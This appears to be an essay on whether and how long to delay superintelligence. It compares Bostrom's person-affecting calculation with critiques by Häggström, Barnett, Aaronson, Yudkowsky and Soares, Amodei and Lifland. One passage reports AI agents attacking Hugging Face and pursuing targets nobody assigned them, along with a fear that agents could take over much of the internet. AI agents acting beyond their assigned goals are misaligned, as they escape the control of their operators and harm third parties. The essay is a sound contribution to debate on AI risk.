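Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. If developers launch now, the expected number of survivors is 80% of eight billion, or 6.4 billion. If they wait, about 620 million people die during the decade, at 170,000 a day, and the expected number of survivors is 81% of the remaining 7.38 billion, or about 5.98 billion. On the person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist now, the delay is worse by about 420 million lives.

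The result reverses on the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 10¹⁴ expected lives, more than 200,000 times the loss among existing people.

This calculation leaves out a great deal:

- It treats everyone who dies during the delay as someone whom superintelligence would have saved.
- It ignores babies born during the delay, and it keeps the number of daily deaths constant although people will age.
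- It assumes that a failed launch kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind.
- It gives humanity the same enormous future after any successful launch, and no other catastrophe can happen during the ten years.

The first assumption favours launching now, and the third favours waiting. Neither could turn 420 million into 10¹⁴.

Different estimates can change either side's conclusion without changing its moral view. For existing people, the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk to about 13% rather than 19%. For someone who counts future people, it is worthwhile if the future would contain more than about 42 billion lives, only five times today's population. The future might be smaller than that. If a 20% risk of extinction returned every century, as in one of Thorstad's examples, the future might add only four billion lives. A one-point reduction in risk would then save 40 million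 of them, and launching now would be better even on the impersonal view.

People who value future lives only partially may still want a longer delay. One reader changed Bostrom's model to assume that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this change lengthens the delay from eight months to almost 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

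### Would an AI civilisation make up the loss?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, argues that the usual case for delay is less utilitarian than it looks. The argument is normally that reducing the risk of extinction matters far more than reaching a good future slightly earlier, and that delaying AI reduces that risk. Barnett thinks this reasoning holds for an asteroid strike, which would leave no civilisation. But if AI systems killed or displaced humanity, they might build a large civilisation of their own, and a utilitarian who counts everyone's well-being equally should count the AIs' well-being too.

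The argument is incomplete without evidence that the AI civilisation would contain less well-being, perhaps because AI systems feel nothing or would create a great deal of suffering. Barnett says people rarely offer such evidence, and he suspects they simply prefer the human species. Without that preference, he thinks the decision should rest on the interests of people now alive, which favour faster AI unless the risk is high.

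One critic answered that treating the two civilisations as equally valuable was itself a very strong claim. Barnett replied that, given our ignorance, an AI civilisation might as easily be better than ours as worse.

He is right that the asteroid argument doesn't carry over automatically, but the ten-year example shows that his position is fragile. On the impersonal view, delay is still better if the AI civilisation would, on average, be less valuable than the human one by more than about four parts in a million, and an equally small average advantage for the AI civilisation would favour launching now. A utilitarian can ignore which civilisation would be better only if she expects them to be almost exactly equal in value, and it is hard to see why she would. Someone who wants humans to survive for their own sake doesn't face this problem, but she should say openly that this is what she values.

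### The criticisms of Bostrom's model

Häggström calls the policy that Bostrom's paper seems to support reckless. His main objection is that the paper considers only people alive today. Bostrom states this limit clearly and leaves the impersonal view for later work, but Häggström thinks a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if policymakers may read it.

His other objections apply even if only existing people count. Bostrom's model measures how long and how well people live, and mostly leaves out what else they want. Häggström wants humanity to continue after him, and he is an existing person. He also guesses that ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, though the coin toss suggests he is right about the direction. Finally, he objects that Bostrom never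 mentions consent. Häggström would require at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before a launch.

Bostrom has answered similar criticisms from other readers. He said the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He thinks the person-affecting view is worth studying separately because it may be one part of a more complicated morality, though he doesn't regard it as the whole truth. He added that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever exist. Critics cited climate policy and rules for storing nuclear waste for centuries as counterexamples, but Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on these than on present needs, and leave later generations large debts.

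A different reader found a troubling consequence in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the risk figure can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, but the reader argued that the gamble is even worse because it would probably leave no later generations.

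Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat a lottery in which someone kills people differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the outcomes are identical. That seems right, but someone who judges by outcomes alone can't give this answer. Once Bostrom allows that how people die can matter as well as how many die, Häggström can reply that it also matters whether anyone consulted the people put at risk.

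Other readers questioned the list of possible outcomes. Medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, he says, waiting 50 years might harm them no more than waiting ten years would now. A failed launch could also be worse than death if it left people in permanent servitude, an outcome the model doesn't include. But he notes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone.

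### A limit that can be used only once

Scott Aaronson's limit is much lower, at most 2%. He calls it his "Faust parameter", after the scholar who sold his soul to the devil for knowledge. It is the highest probability of existential catastrophe someone would accept so that humanity could learn the answers to its greatest questions.

Aaronson's 2% limit applies to the total risk humanity would take in exchange for all the benefits of superintelligence. A company that accepted a 2% risk for each new model would expose people to that risk again with every release, each time for only a small part of the benefit. To keep the total risk at 2% over the 35 releases in Häggström's example, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%.

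The total would rise more slowly if one safe release were good evidence that the next would be safe. But companies release each new model because it is more capable than the last, so this evidence is weakest for the models that matter most. Because several companies are releasing models, each would also have to count the others' risks against the same 2%.

### The outcome-based case for a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that countries should ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. They point out that companies can't choose exactly what goals the AI systems they train end up with. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly have goals incompatible with human survival, and that humanity would not get a second attempt.

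Their argument is entirely about outcomes. If a launch is almost certain to kill everyone, the cures add almost nothing to its expected value, because nobody would be left to benefit from them. According to Bostrom, they favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely.

Bostrom replies that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone still dies, of old age or something else. But if the risk were 99%, his simple formula would count against an immediate launch. Under his model of delay, the best wait would then be 22 years if safety work cut the remaining risk by 5% a year. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore about the probability. They would still disagree after those 22 years, because his model would allow a launch at a risk of 32%.

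### The outcome-based case for slowing down

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic is building such systems, called for a slower pace in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he had become more worried because AI was speeding up progress by helping to build its own successors, and because the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

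He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from the weak ones of that time. They can learn a great deal from current models, so he believed that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His reasoning is close to Bostrom's case for a late pause, except that he thinks it is already time to slow down. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and then seeking agreement with other governments. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds his condition that slowing down must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

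In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the danger depends on how people build and govern the technology. This is a fair warning about every calculation above that starts from a given risk. But we still need an estimate, because somebody has to judge how dangerous a system is after its builders have made their choices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

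Amodei called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He suggested that the law could require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares frontier AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver ought to stop. He first understood Amodei to be offering to slow to about 50 km/h, but later decided that 85 was closer to the truth. If superintelligence were six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay it by only 84 days.

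The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) objects on different grounds in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He doubts that researchers are a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe. He thinks getting the risk very low would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate, and resume only if China were determined to race.

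Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how fast safety research can go. But slow research doesn't by itself justify a long delay. In Bostrom's model, with a starting risk of 20%, people should wait 2.6 years if safety improves by 50% a year, but shouldn't wait at all if it improves by 5%. To justify a delay of many years when progress is slow, Lifland has to assume a high starting risk, give some weight to future people, or hold that nobody may impose a large risk on everyone else.

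### Which disagreements calm would settle

| Question | Kind of disagreement | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is an early launch to kill everyone? | Fact | Yudkowsky and Soares think it almost certain. Amodei thinks it depends on how people build AI. |
| How much safety does a year of delay buy? | Fact | Amodei thinks a year or two could help greatly. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. |
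| Can countries stop or slow AI together? | Fact | Lifland would pause first and then negotiate. Amodei thinks stopping is infeasible. |
| Do people who may never exist count? | Value | Bostrom leaves them out of this calculation. Häggström objects. |
| Would an AI civilisation be as good as ours? | Both | Barnett sees no reason to assume that it would be worse. His critics do. |
| May a few people take the risk for everyone? | Value | Häggström requires consent from a majority of humanity. Bostrom's model has no place for it. |

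Setting emotion aside could help with some of the factual questions. Longing for a cure may lead a researcher to underestimate the danger, and someone who dreads AI may refuse to believe that safety research is working. But even perfectly calm people would have no earlier superintelligences to learn from. Forecasters who argued politely about AI for months hardly changed each other's estimates.

Staying calm would help even less with the questions of value. Bostrom and Häggström both take the risk of extinction seriously, and each could reproduce the other's calculation correctly. They would still disagree about whom the calculation should include and whether those people should be consulted.

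Feelings may even have brought some of the right considerations to people's attention. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His grief isn't evidence of how dangerous a new model is, but it does remind him that delay has victims, which is easy to forget when extinction is the only outcome anyone describes.

Each side's favourite comparisons also work partly by arousing feelings. Opponents of AI compare building it to Russian roulette, which makes the risk vivid but leaves out any benefit. Bostrom prefers to compare it to dangerous surgery for a fatal disease, which includes the benefit. But surgery endangers only one patient, who has usually agreed to it, and the patient's children live on if it fails. A calm reader can notice these omissions but must still decide how much they matter, and a man of 80 with heart disease and a woman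 of 25 who hopes for grandchildren may reasonably give different answers.
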